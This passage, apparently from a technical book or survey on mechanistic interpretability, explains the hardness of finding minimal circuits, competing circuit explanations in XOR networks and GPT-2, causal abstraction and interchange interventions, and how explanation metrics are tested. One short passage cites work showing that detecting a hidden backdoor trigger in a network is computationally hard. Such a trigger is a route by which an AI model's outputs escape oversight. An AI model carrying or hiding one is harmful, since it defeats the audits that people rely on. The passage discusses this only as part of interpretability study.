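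All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast algorithm that succeeds on every network, but one might still succeed on every network that anyone wants to explain, since the networks in the proofs are built from lists of acquaintances and logical formulas rather than trained. Ramaswamy acknowledges this limitation of his results, as do Barceló and colleagues of theirs. Ramaswamy also expects circuits that do more complicated things to be at least as hard, because his hard cases are rather simple-looking circuits. That doesn't follow, because a circuit that does something complicated can have a regular structure that makes it easy to search.

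Finding a sufficient circuit for one input is in NP, so we can translate it efficiently into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true. This gives some hope of finding such circuits, because programs called SAT solvers can solve many of the formulas that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues recommend exploring this approach, which also applies to ablating, clamping and patching on one input, but they have not tried it on a trained network. For global circuits, no efficient translation into SAT exists unless the second level of the polynomial hierarchy is no harder than NP.

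They give several replies to the worst-case objection. Because so little is known about the structure of trained networks, they think it sensible to start by asking what can be solved without assuming any. Some kinds of structure could help in principle. If a network had many redundant circuits, for instance, it would be easier to find one, though the researcher would then have to choose between rival explanations. But they say the evidence so far is against structure that makes the general problem easy. They also point to theoretical limits on how well any rule of thumb can do on intractable problems. If helpful structure exists, researchers will have to describe it before they can design algorithms whose guarantees rely on it.

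Adolfi and colleagues cite experiments in which circuits turned out to be unfaithful, larger than necessary or useless for editing the network. These experiments show that current methods often return poor circuits, but they are weak evidence that good circuits are hard to find, because crude methods or narrow tests could also be the cause. Arora and colleagues got smaller circuits from the same language model just by ranking its neurons more accurately, so the methods cause some of the problem.

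Hadad and colleagues provide a little evidence on the other side by proving that some greedy circuits in their trained digit classifier were already the smallest possible. But we can't infer from one small network how the time needed for such proofs grows with network size. Researchers could find out by running exact searches on trained networks of increasing size and recording the time. If the time grew slowly, the worst-case results would matter much less for networks of that kind.

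## When several small circuits explain the same behaviour

If several circuits of the same size passed the test, even a fast exact search would leave the user to choose between them. Researchers rarely allow for this when they write about "the circuit" for a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters the data can determine uniquely.

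In van Fraassen's example of a car crash, the physician and the town planner gave different explanations because they asked different questions. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the question and the method, so any explanations that still differed were competing answers to the same question.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

They trained a network to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They ran each one on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and called it perfect if it always gave the right answer on their test data. They found 85 perfect circuits of all sizes, so some probably contain others plus a few superfluous parts.

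Méloux and colleagues then asked which logic gate each neuron in a circuit computes. Activity is a continuous number, so to read a neuron as a gate, we must choose a boundary above which its activity counts as 1. Suppose a neuron's activity is high when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. The neuron computes "neither" if we put the boundary just below the highest level, but "not both" if we put it just above the lowest. The researchers worked through each circuit layer by layer and counted every combination of gates that fitted the activity, finding 535.8 per circuit on average and 45,543 in total.

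They also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. They tested each mapping of steps to neurons by copying a neuron's activity from one input into a run on another, and accepted the mapping only if the output always changed as the formula predicted. They tried just two hand-picked formulas and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total.

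The counts rise steeply with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained further networks, each on one logic gate, and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

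Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates a single network had to learn rose from one to four, and showed no clear trend after that. A network with more to learn may have less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so we can't predict from these two trends how many explanations to expect for them.

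Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate by chance, so multiple explanations do not depend on training. In a larger network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones, they tested only the last few layers, which have ten neurons including their inputs. Those layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to the untouched earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

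### Two circuits for indirect object identification

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. Their method gives every connection an adjustable score that determines how likely it is to stay in the circuit. It then tunes the scores to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ₁ L_sparsity + λ₂ L_complete + λ₃ L_overlap.

The first term penalises wrong answers from the circuit, and the second penalises size. The third penalises any ability the rest of the network still has to do the task without the circuit. The fourth, which is new, penalises connections that an earlier circuit already uses. The λs set how much each penalty counts. Removed connections contribute zero.

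For indirect object identification (IOI), the search found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name in every test sentence. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 found in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 of the IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues collected in this way.

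The two IOI circuits look much more alike if we count components instead of connections. Each uses about 70% of the network's components, and the overlap is 64%. They mostly connect the same components in different ways, and neither is small by component count, the measure by which the 2022 circuit had 26 heads.

Removing either circuit from the network lowers accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although over 90% of the other circuit's connections remain. So the two circuits are also not independent backups. If they were, the other circuit would still do the task, as in the earlier example of a model with two identical chains. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the remaining circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are active in normal operation, but running each one alone shows only that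 it can do the task, not that the intact network does it that way.

### A circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues then looked for an essential core by taking the connections that many IOI circuits shared. They found three that form a single path from the input through the first MLP to head 7 of layer 10 (counting from zero) and then to the output. With everything else zeroed, the model still produces the right name in 86.7% of sentences.

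Wang and colleagues had classified this head as one of the two negative name movers, which push against the correct name in the intact model. In the three-connection circuit, the same head probably produces the correct answers. The circuit lacks the connections that determine where the head attends, so the head should attend to all the words equally. It would then push hardest against the name that occurs twice, leaving the correct name ahead.

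Removing any one of the three connections from the full network leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using any of the three, it found no good circuit for IOI as a whole. It did find good circuits for sentences that mention the repeated name first, and others for sentences that mention it second. Whether the core is necessary therefore depends on which sentences a single circuit has to cover.

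Testing circuits by zero-ablation affects these results. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times on IOI, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer.

| What replaces a removed connection | Average connections per circuit | Connections in any circuit | Connections in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a corrupted sentence | 353 | 608 | 174 |
| Zero | 2,195 | 6,951 | 302 |

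Values from a corrupted sentence still supply ordinary information, such as the grammar, but zeros remove that too. With zeros, the circuit has to supply much more itself, and there are probably many ways to do so. Overlap can also be low without zeroing. Another method, which uses values from corrupted sentences, produced pairs of IOI circuits that overlapped by as little as 6.4% when they only had to prefer the right name. The lowest overlap rose to 34% under a stricter test, which required the circuits to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word.

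Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, though it is weaker evidence than the experiments. They argue that there are so many possible circuits that two very different ones must have nearly the same effect on a given set of prompts. This assumes that the parts' contributions simply add up. They prove that the two circuits behave like each other, but they assume that both also behave like the full network. The number of distinguishable effects also multiplies with every added prompt, which limits how many prompts the argument can cover. For GPT-2 small, which has 156 removable parts by the proof's count, it guarantees a match on only about 20 prompts if one part can shift the answer by as much as the permitted error.

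Competing circuits also appear when researchers aren't looking for them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit found. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

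### Behaviours spread over many heads

When many components contribute to a behaviour, many different small subsets of them can explain it, as with the refusal score that any 50 of 100 heads could supply. Gao and Gao propose a reason why the ability to learn labels from a prompt is spread across many heads. In Qwen3-4B, no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the model's margin in favour of the right label. If a margin M comes from the heads' direct contributions and no head can add more than β, at least M/β heads must contribute. With a limit of 0.2 per head, a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads.

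The model uses far more than seven heads. When Gao and Gao swapped the query sentence for one of the other class, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the margin and 46 for 80%. With only 79 heads running at the point where the model answers, about 60% of the margin remained. They then added heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words, bringing the total to 189. With these heads, the margin was larger than in the intact model, because the heads left out push against the answer on balance. So 189 heads are enough to recover the full margin, but a smaller set might be too.

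They also tested whether a few strong heads could replace the rest. Knocking out 17 of the 20 main "reader" heads lowered the margin by 0.89 on one set of prompts. Quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half the loss, and amplifying them further made things worse. The 17 must carry some information that the three lack, which limits how freely one subset can replace another.

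Other steps of the same process are concentrated in fewer heads. Two heads account for much of how the model identifies the query sentence's class, and sixteen detect whether a label has occurred before. Gao and Gao suggest that researchers report, for each step, whether the model concentrates it in a few heads or sums it over many. For a summed step, they describe the direction that the heads jointly read or write in the residual stream and check that it matters more than random directions.

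### Compact circuits

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller circuit for subject–verb agreement. In the language model Pythia-1b, 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the information that makes the model write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Replacing their activity with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Patching in their activity from a sentence with "key" instead of "keys", or the reverse, produced 83% of the effect of changing the noun itself. This second test leaves the rest of the network running, so it doesn't show that the circuit could do the task alone.

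Yao and colleagues do not call the circuit complete or the smallest possible. They chose some neurons by hand, and a second head carries a weaker signal by another route. The network also produced the same behaviour by different routes at different points in training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, it had 99% accuracy and relied on two heads in layer 15. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important.

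Researchers can also train networks to have small circuits. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 neurons were zeroed, and 20% when only those 11 were zeroed. Of 15 further prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons that passed the 95% test, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons. Each circuit covers a single prompt.

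In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead restricted the weights, training language models in which most weights are zero. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. Removing a circuit's few components severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

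None of these three studies looked for rival circuits by penalising overlap, so the circuits they found may not be unique. Sparse training might reduce the number of alternatives, as training on more gates did in the small networks. Researchers could test this by running Chen and colleagues' search on a weight-sparse model.

### Trying the replies on XOR

A researcher with several circuits that pass the same test could prefer the smallest, apply a stricter causal test, treat the circuits as versions of one explanation, or accept them all as long as their predictions agree. Méloux and colleagues list the results for a second XOR network in enough detail to try each option. This network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings in total. Only four of 56 formulas for XOR have mappings that pass the intervention test, and those four have 12 such mappings in total.

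Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves more than one explanation, because one of the 12 smallest circuits has 24 readings. All 24 use the same neurons and connections, so counting components cannot separate them. Preferring the shortest formula eliminates some readings, but two have the same formula and assign its parts to different neurons. In one, the first neuron of the first hidden layer computes "not both" and the second computes "neither"; in the other, these are swapped. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

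A stricter causal test resolves the disagreement about these two neurons. In all 12 mappings that pass the intervention test, the second neuron distinguishes "both" from the other cases, and the first and third each distinguish "neither" from the rest. The mappings still differ on whether the first or the third carries a given step. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify each omission. An explanation could then leave out the first or third neuron only by showing that it makes no difference, and would have to include both if both make a difference. Similarly, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, questions about forcing single components on ruled out all but the larger circuit. The stricter test may therefore give a unique explanation that is not the smallest one.

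Many of the remaining rivals are the same explanation in different words. Two of the four formulas are

- (A or B) and not (A and B);
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B)).

These are logically equivalent, and their mappings use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are a similar pair, with a redundant check that A or B is on. The 12 mappings therefore reduce to two algorithms, one with two possible placements in the network and one with four.

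Bayat Makou and colleagues developed a way to test whether circuits in language models are equivalent. They had five models repeat sequences of unrelated words, and ran ACDC separately on groups of common and rare words, which produced 75 circuits. The results suggest a shared mechanism, although the circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the method detected two mechanisms.

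One recommendation is to run a search several times and keep the connections that most runs select. This finds the connections that ordinary searches agree on, but it may not find any that every possible circuit needs. When Chen and colleagues penalised overlap between circuits, they found almost no connections common to all of them.

The last reply is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation and get the same predictions. The 59 XOR circuits all give the same predictions of the network's output on ordinary inputs, so any of them will do for that purpose. But as in the "A or B" network, their predictions can differ when the network is edited. A circuit that omits the third neuron implies that ablating it will change nothing, while a circuit that relies on it may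 imply that ablating it will make the output wrong. An experiment can show which prediction is right, which matters to someone who wants to delete a behaviour.

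## Building and testing a coarser explanation

Someone who only wants to know what algorithm a network follows does not have to choose between circuits that follow the same algorithm with different neurons. A coarse explanation may be enough. It describes the network with a few high-level variables, each standing for many components, as in "The model finds the repeated name and outputs the other." Such explanations are easy to invent, and one that correctly predicts the network's outputs may still be wrong, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Causal abstraction is a theory of what makes a coarse explanation true of a network.

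In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose the theory of that name as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They want a simpler account of a network to be connected to its internals, so that it is more than a "just-so" story. Scientists who study the weather or the economy also need simpler accounts, but unlike interpretability researchers, they can't measure and change every part of their system exactly.

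### Two descriptions of one system

The definition comes from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018). A causal model is a set of variables. Some are inputs, and each of the others has an equation that gives its value in terms of the rest. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. A neural network is a causal model with a variable for each neuron's activity, and both ablation and patching are interventions on it.

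Beckers and Halpern give the example of a vote on a proposal. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements, and 99 people then vote. The detailed model has a variable for every vote. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33 that respond to the advertisements in similar ways, and has a variable for each group's total and one for the winner. An alignment map translates detailed states into coarse ones, here by adding up each group's votes.

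There are now two ways to work out the effect of an intervention in coarse terms. We can intervene on the detailed model, let it run, and translate the result. Or we can translate the intervention and carry it out on the coarse model. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both routes always end in the same place. If the two models take the same inputs, the requirement is

τ( L(u, i) ) = H( u, ω(i) ) for every input u and every allowed intervention i,

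where L is the detailed model, H the coarse one, τ the alignment map, and ω(i) the coarse counterpart of i.

Beckers and Halpern require the counterpart of each intervention to follow from τ, so the researcher can't choose it freely. Suppose the second variable copies the first in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. If we could pair "set the first variable to 1" in the first model with "set both variables to 1" in the second, each model would pass as an abstraction of the other, although they differ causally.

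Some interventions have no counterpart in the coarse model. For example, forcing one person to vote yes does not fix any group's total, so the coarse model cannot predict the result. A coarse explanation therefore needs a list of the interventions it covers, and an engineer who plans to edit single neurons should check that list. The map must also not merge states that have different effects. Replacing three variables with their sum works only if their effects depend on nothing but the sum, much as Yablo's proportional causes leave out only distinctions that make no difference.

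### A network that adds three digits

Suppose a small network adds three digits, x, y and z. Our hypothesis is that it first forms S = x + y and then adds z. Its answers can't support this over the rival hypothesis that it starts with y + z, because the total is the same either way. We have to look inside, where we find a layer of three neurons:

- p carries x + y, but never rises above 9;
- q carries the excess of x + y over 9, or 0 if there is none;
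- r carries z.

The output is p + q + r. Suppose we first guess that p alone carries S. To test this, we use an interchange intervention, a kind of patching. We run the network on a base input, but give the chosen neurons the activity they have on a source input. We then make the corresponding swap in the high-level model and compare the outputs.

Let the base be 2, 3, 4 and the source 1, 6, 8. In the high-level model, S is 7 on the source, so the swap gives 7 + 4 = 11. In the network, p is 7 on the source, and q is 0 and r is 4 on the base, so the swap gives 7 + 0 + 4, which is also 11. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tests in which the two results agree.

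| Base | Source | Hypothesis | Network, swapping p | Network, swapping p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 1, 6, 8 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 + 0 + 4 = 11 | 7 + 0 + 4 = 11 |
| 0, 4, 7 | 3, 5, 1 | 8 + 7 = 15 | 8 + 0 + 7 = 15 | 8 + 0 + 7 = 15 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 8, 7, 2 | 15 + 0 = 15 | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 | 9 + 6 + 0 = 15 |
| 9, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 | 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 |
| 6, 7, 1 | 9, 4, 6 | 13 + 1 = 14 | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 |

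On these five pairs, IIA is 60% if we swap p alone and 100% if we swap p and q together. So the hypothesis was right, but the alignment map should have been S = p + q. The last pair is a poor test because both inputs have the same first sum, so the swap changes nothing, and the pair would pass even if the swapped neurons had no effect on the output. Over all possible pairs of inputs, p alone scores only 33%, so an IIA figure means little unless we know which pairs the researcher tested.

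In real networks, a high-level variable may be spread over many neurons that also help carry other variables. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to cover this. The researcher first re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates, for example by rotating it, then swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back. A common method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and trains the rotation until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

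### What the tolerance measures

Most scientific models are only roughly right. The ideal gas law, for instance, is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore relax the definition. The user chooses a distance d between high-level states, and the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if

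d( τ( L(u, i) ), H( u, ω(i) ) ) ≤ α for every input u and every allowed intervention i.

The tolerance is thus a limit on the worst error in the coarse model's predictions about interventions. With α = 0, the definition reduces to the exact one. We can apply the same idea to the swaps of p alone, using the difference between the predicted and actual totals as the distance. The worst error is 9, which occurs when the source's first two digits are both 9 and the base's first two digits add up to 9 or less. The average error over all pairs is about 2.3.

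Whether the worst error or the average error matters more depends on how the explanation will be used. Beckers and colleagues also define measures that average the error over inputs or give the probability of a serious error. They note that the worst case can be irrelevant. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heating to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, though the temperature could still average 70°F. A safety engineer has more reason to consider rare cases, because people who write jailbreaks look for them.

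### Can any algorithm fit any network?

The definition sets no limit on how complicated the alignment map may be. Researchers mostly use rotations, but nothing in the theory obliges them to. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task passes as an abstraction of any network that performs it. The result covers interventions that swap in values from other runs, as interchange interventions do. It needs five assumptions:

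1. It is possible to list all the inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
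5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable in practice. They prove, for instance, that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds a map that works like a look-up table. The map reversibly rewrites a layer's activity as a list of new numbers. There are far more real numbers than inputs, so each new number can identify the layer's whole state, and therefore the input. The researcher can then work out the value of any variable in any algorithm from any one of these numbers. A swap replaces a number from the base run with one from the source run, which makes a list that no ordinary input produces. The researcher can therefore have this list stand for activity that makes the rest of the network output whatever the algorithm predicts. The third assumption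 guarantees that such activity exists.

The theorem doesn't apply to the adding network because the network loses information. The inputs 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4 produce the same p, q and r, so no map can recover y + z from them. If the layer had a fourth neuron that copied x, and no later part of the network used it, the four neurons together would identify the input. The false hypothesis that the network starts by computing y + z could then pass every interchange test by using a look-up map.

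Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps for indirect object identification, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name. The alignment map was a small neural network built to be reversible.

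With an eight-layer map, IIA for the largest model was nearly perfect before training, when the weights were random, and throughout training, although the model only began to do the task at around step 3,000. The algorithm also fitted the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though less well after training than before it. The map can't change an ordinary run, because converting activity to the new coordinates and back leaves it unchanged. But during a swap, the map itself can supply the right answer.

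These maps worked on sentences outside their training data, so they had not merely memorised the training sentences. But they failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training data. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

### What could justify a restriction

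The usual reply is that researchers should allow only maps that fit how networks encode information. If each variable has its own group of neurons, the map should pick out those neurons. If variables correspond to directions in a layer's activity, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, the map should be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues accept that causal abstraction needs such a restriction to be informative, but ask how anyone could know which restriction is right.

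Sutter and colleagues' own results give some support to rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only late in training. But they say they can't turn this into a formal argument. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. A method that assumes linear encoding is also poor evidence for it, since the argument risks being circular. Other researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. One direction per variable is therefore too simple, although rotations can still isolate the few dimensions that contain the curve.

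A better justification may depend on which variables the rest of the network could use. Attention heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the activity they receive, so they can immediately use a variable that lies along a direction. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer network, we have little reason to think that the next component uses it. This argument favours simple maps but doesn't single out rotations, because an MLP also has a nonlinear step.

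Some checks don't depend on any theory of encoding. We can repeat the analysis on networks with random weights, as with the probes described earlier. The eight-layer map fails this check because it does just as well on them. We can also test the map on names that were not in its training data, and count the map as part of the explanation when we measure its length. "The order is ABAB or ABBA" is short, but the whole explanation must include the eight-layer network that reads the order off the activity, which makes it long and mostly unreadable.

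### Finding the inputs where an account holds

An IIA of 60% could mean that an account is unreliable everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, published a method in May 2026 for telling these apart:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. For each pair of inputs, make the swap in both directions, and link the two inputs if the results match the account both times.
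3. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have links.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group, to check that its boundary is not an accident of the sample.

Finding the largest group in which every pair has a link is the clique problem again, so the search is greedy. In the adding network, if we swap p alone, the 55% of inputs whose first two digits add up to 9 or less form such a group. In all the other inputs, the first two digits add up to more than 9, and noticing this excess would lead us to q.

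Li and colleagues first trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a simple comparison between tokens. One place in the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. But in the group of inputs where this account worked, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer was the same as C, and the place actually held C. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the order in which the model combines the three parts. It uses the formula above rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", which no test of the outputs could have shown because the two formulas are logically equivalent.

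They then gave Gemma-2-2B lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the hypothesis held for the first three positions and the last, and failed for the six in between. A simple rule based on those four positions selected inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%. A classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features raised this to 98%.

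The third case is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for activity in Llama 3.1 8B that represents the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two cities that share it should change nothing, as in the last row of the table above, so a swap with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the activity separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

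A researcher could use this method to rescue a bad hypothesis by discarding every input that contradicts it. The classifier partly guards against this because it must predict in advance where the account will hold. The group should also contain inputs that differ in the variable at issue, as the four positions do. Li and colleagues have mostly tested accounts with a single variable, and they expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

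### Testing the tests

Researchers usually can't check whether a measure such as IIA accepts the right explanations, because they don't know the true explanation of a trained network. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations. The systems included a gas, a population of predators and prey, an old processor chip, and a transformer whose weights a compiler had produced from a known program. For each system, they also made broken versions of the explanation, then tested more than thirty measures to see whether they could distinguish the good explanations from the broken ones.

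Measures based on causal abstraction did best, but IIA was not the best of them. In six experiments with subtle faults, it detected only two. IIA compares only the final outputs, so it can miss errors in the variables between input and output. It also doesn't test the claim that the parts an explanation leaves out make no difference. Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error. In one version, the researcher

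1. picks random values for one or more high-level variables;
2. picks a random low-level state that the alignment map translates into those values;
3. in some trials, adds noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out;
4. measures how far the result is from the high-level model's prediction, and averages over many trials.

This measure detected all six faults. Without the noise in the third step, it missed two. The noise would also expose a flaw in our account of the adding network. If we use p alone and consider only inputs whose first two digits add up to 9 or less, IIA is 100%, because q is always 0. But noise in q changes the total, so q matters to an engineer who might disturb it.

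About 30 interventions were enough to detect a bad explanation in most of the systems, but rare errors take more. If an explanation is wrong in one case in 1,000, a researcher needs about 3,000 random interventions for a 95% chance of hitting at least one such case. This number depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network, though each intervention takes more computation in a larger network.

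The measure doesn't resolve the triviality objection, because, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, a sufficiently contrived alignment map could still pass. They require each low-level variable to belong to at most one high-level variable, which excludes some contrived maps. The requirement also excludes high-level variables that share neurons, unless the researcher first re-expresses the activity in new coordinates, which again means choosing a map.

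### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Sometimes the user only needs to know whether two networks work the same way. If a small model and a large one follow the same algorithm, researchers can study the small one. Sun and Toneva (2026) present a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit for the task, assuming this leaves the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into another's.

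A network should be closer to its own variant than to the other network only about half the time if the two networks share an algorithm, and nearly always if they don't. Sun and Toneva convert this frequency into a score, which is 1 if the comparison can't tell the networks apart and 0 if it always can.

They calibrated the score on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

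For indirect object identification, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Even Pythia models of very different sizes scored high with each other. But two of the Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

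Researchers can use this test without guessing an algorithm, but the problem of encoding remains because the test compares activity by linear transformation. The method also still requires circuit discovery, since researchers need to know which components are outside the circuit to make the variants. An auditor can't tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is.

### What a coarse account needs besides brevity

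Causal abstraction requires an explanation to be true, but not to be short. Every network is an exact abstraction of itself, under a map that leaves each state unchanged. The wish for a shorter explanation comes from the person using it.

For the account "find the repeated name and output the other", the researcher has to say which activity in GPT-2 small represents the repeated name and give a reason to believe the network encodes names that way. Swapping this activity between sentences should then change the answer as the account predicts, including for names not used to find the map. Adding noise to everything the account leaves out should not change the answer by more than the stated tolerance. The researcher also has to state which sentences and interventions the account covers. When Wang and colleagues repeated the other name as well, the model began to make mistakes. "The repeated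 name" has no definite meaning in those sentences, so a coarse account of them would need another variable.

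## Whether coarser explanations avoid the hardness results

An account such as "find the repeated name and output the other" is short, and nobody has to find the smallest set of attention heads in order to state it. It may therefore seem to escape the hardness results for minimal circuits. Whether it does depends on which of three tasks causes the difficulty:

- searching for the smallest object of some kind, such as a circuit;
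- checking that a claim holds for every possible input;
- choosing an alignment map between the network's states and the values of the high-level variables.

Coarse explanations make the first task much easier but help little with the second. They also require the third, which a plain circuit does not, because its parts are already parts of the network.

### Searching among fewer units

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. If we group the heads into 20 modules and look for the smallest set of modules that does the task, we have only 2²⁰ sets to test, or about a million. At a thousand tests a second, that would take under 20 minutes, while testing every set of heads would take about 7 × 10³² years.

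The answer is less precise, because a module stays in the explanation even if only one of its seven or so heads matters. If three modules are enough, we could then search their roughly 21 heads, which form only about two million sets. But this second search might miss the smallest circuit in the network, because the first search would return the three modules even if four heads from four different modules could do the task.

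Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers can simplify the search by treating whole MLP blocks as units. They still recommend using single neurons because, they argue, neurons better reflect how a network computes.

Researchers can also stop asking for the smallest set. Sun and Toneva argue that circuit discovery is hard because it requires minimality. Their test for whether two networks share an algorithm needs only a list of components that make no difference when removed one at a time, which is quick to compile. The list can be wrong if one component backs up another. In the earlier refusal model, for example, both A and B would go on it. Researchers can catch this error by also removing everything on the list at once.

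### Checking every input

Using fewer units does not reduce the computation needed to check a claim over all inputs, because the network has as many possible inputs as before and each one still passes through all its neurons. Finding a set of modules that works on every input would take up to a million of these slow checks.

Even a one-sentence explanation can be hard to check. A bank might explain its credit model by saying that a higher income never lowers the score. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking this kind of claim is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, whose neurons output 0 whenever their total input is negative. The claim is false if the higher earner scores lower in even one pair of applicants who differ only in income, so confirming it means ruling out every such pair.

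The problem can be harder still if we have to choose a candidate before checking it. Wurm considers whether a network has a hidden trigger, a pattern that forces a chosen output whatever input it is added to. If the trigger's values must come from a limited set, this question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as is the search for a global circuit.

### Deciding whether an input matters

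How much computation checking takes is easiest to see in a problem that requires no search. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) asks when we can remove an input from a fixed decision system without changing its decisions. This question is about inputs rather than internal parts, but coarse explanations often imply that some inputs don't matter. For example, the account of indirect object identification implies that it makes no difference whether Mary and John went to a store or a school.

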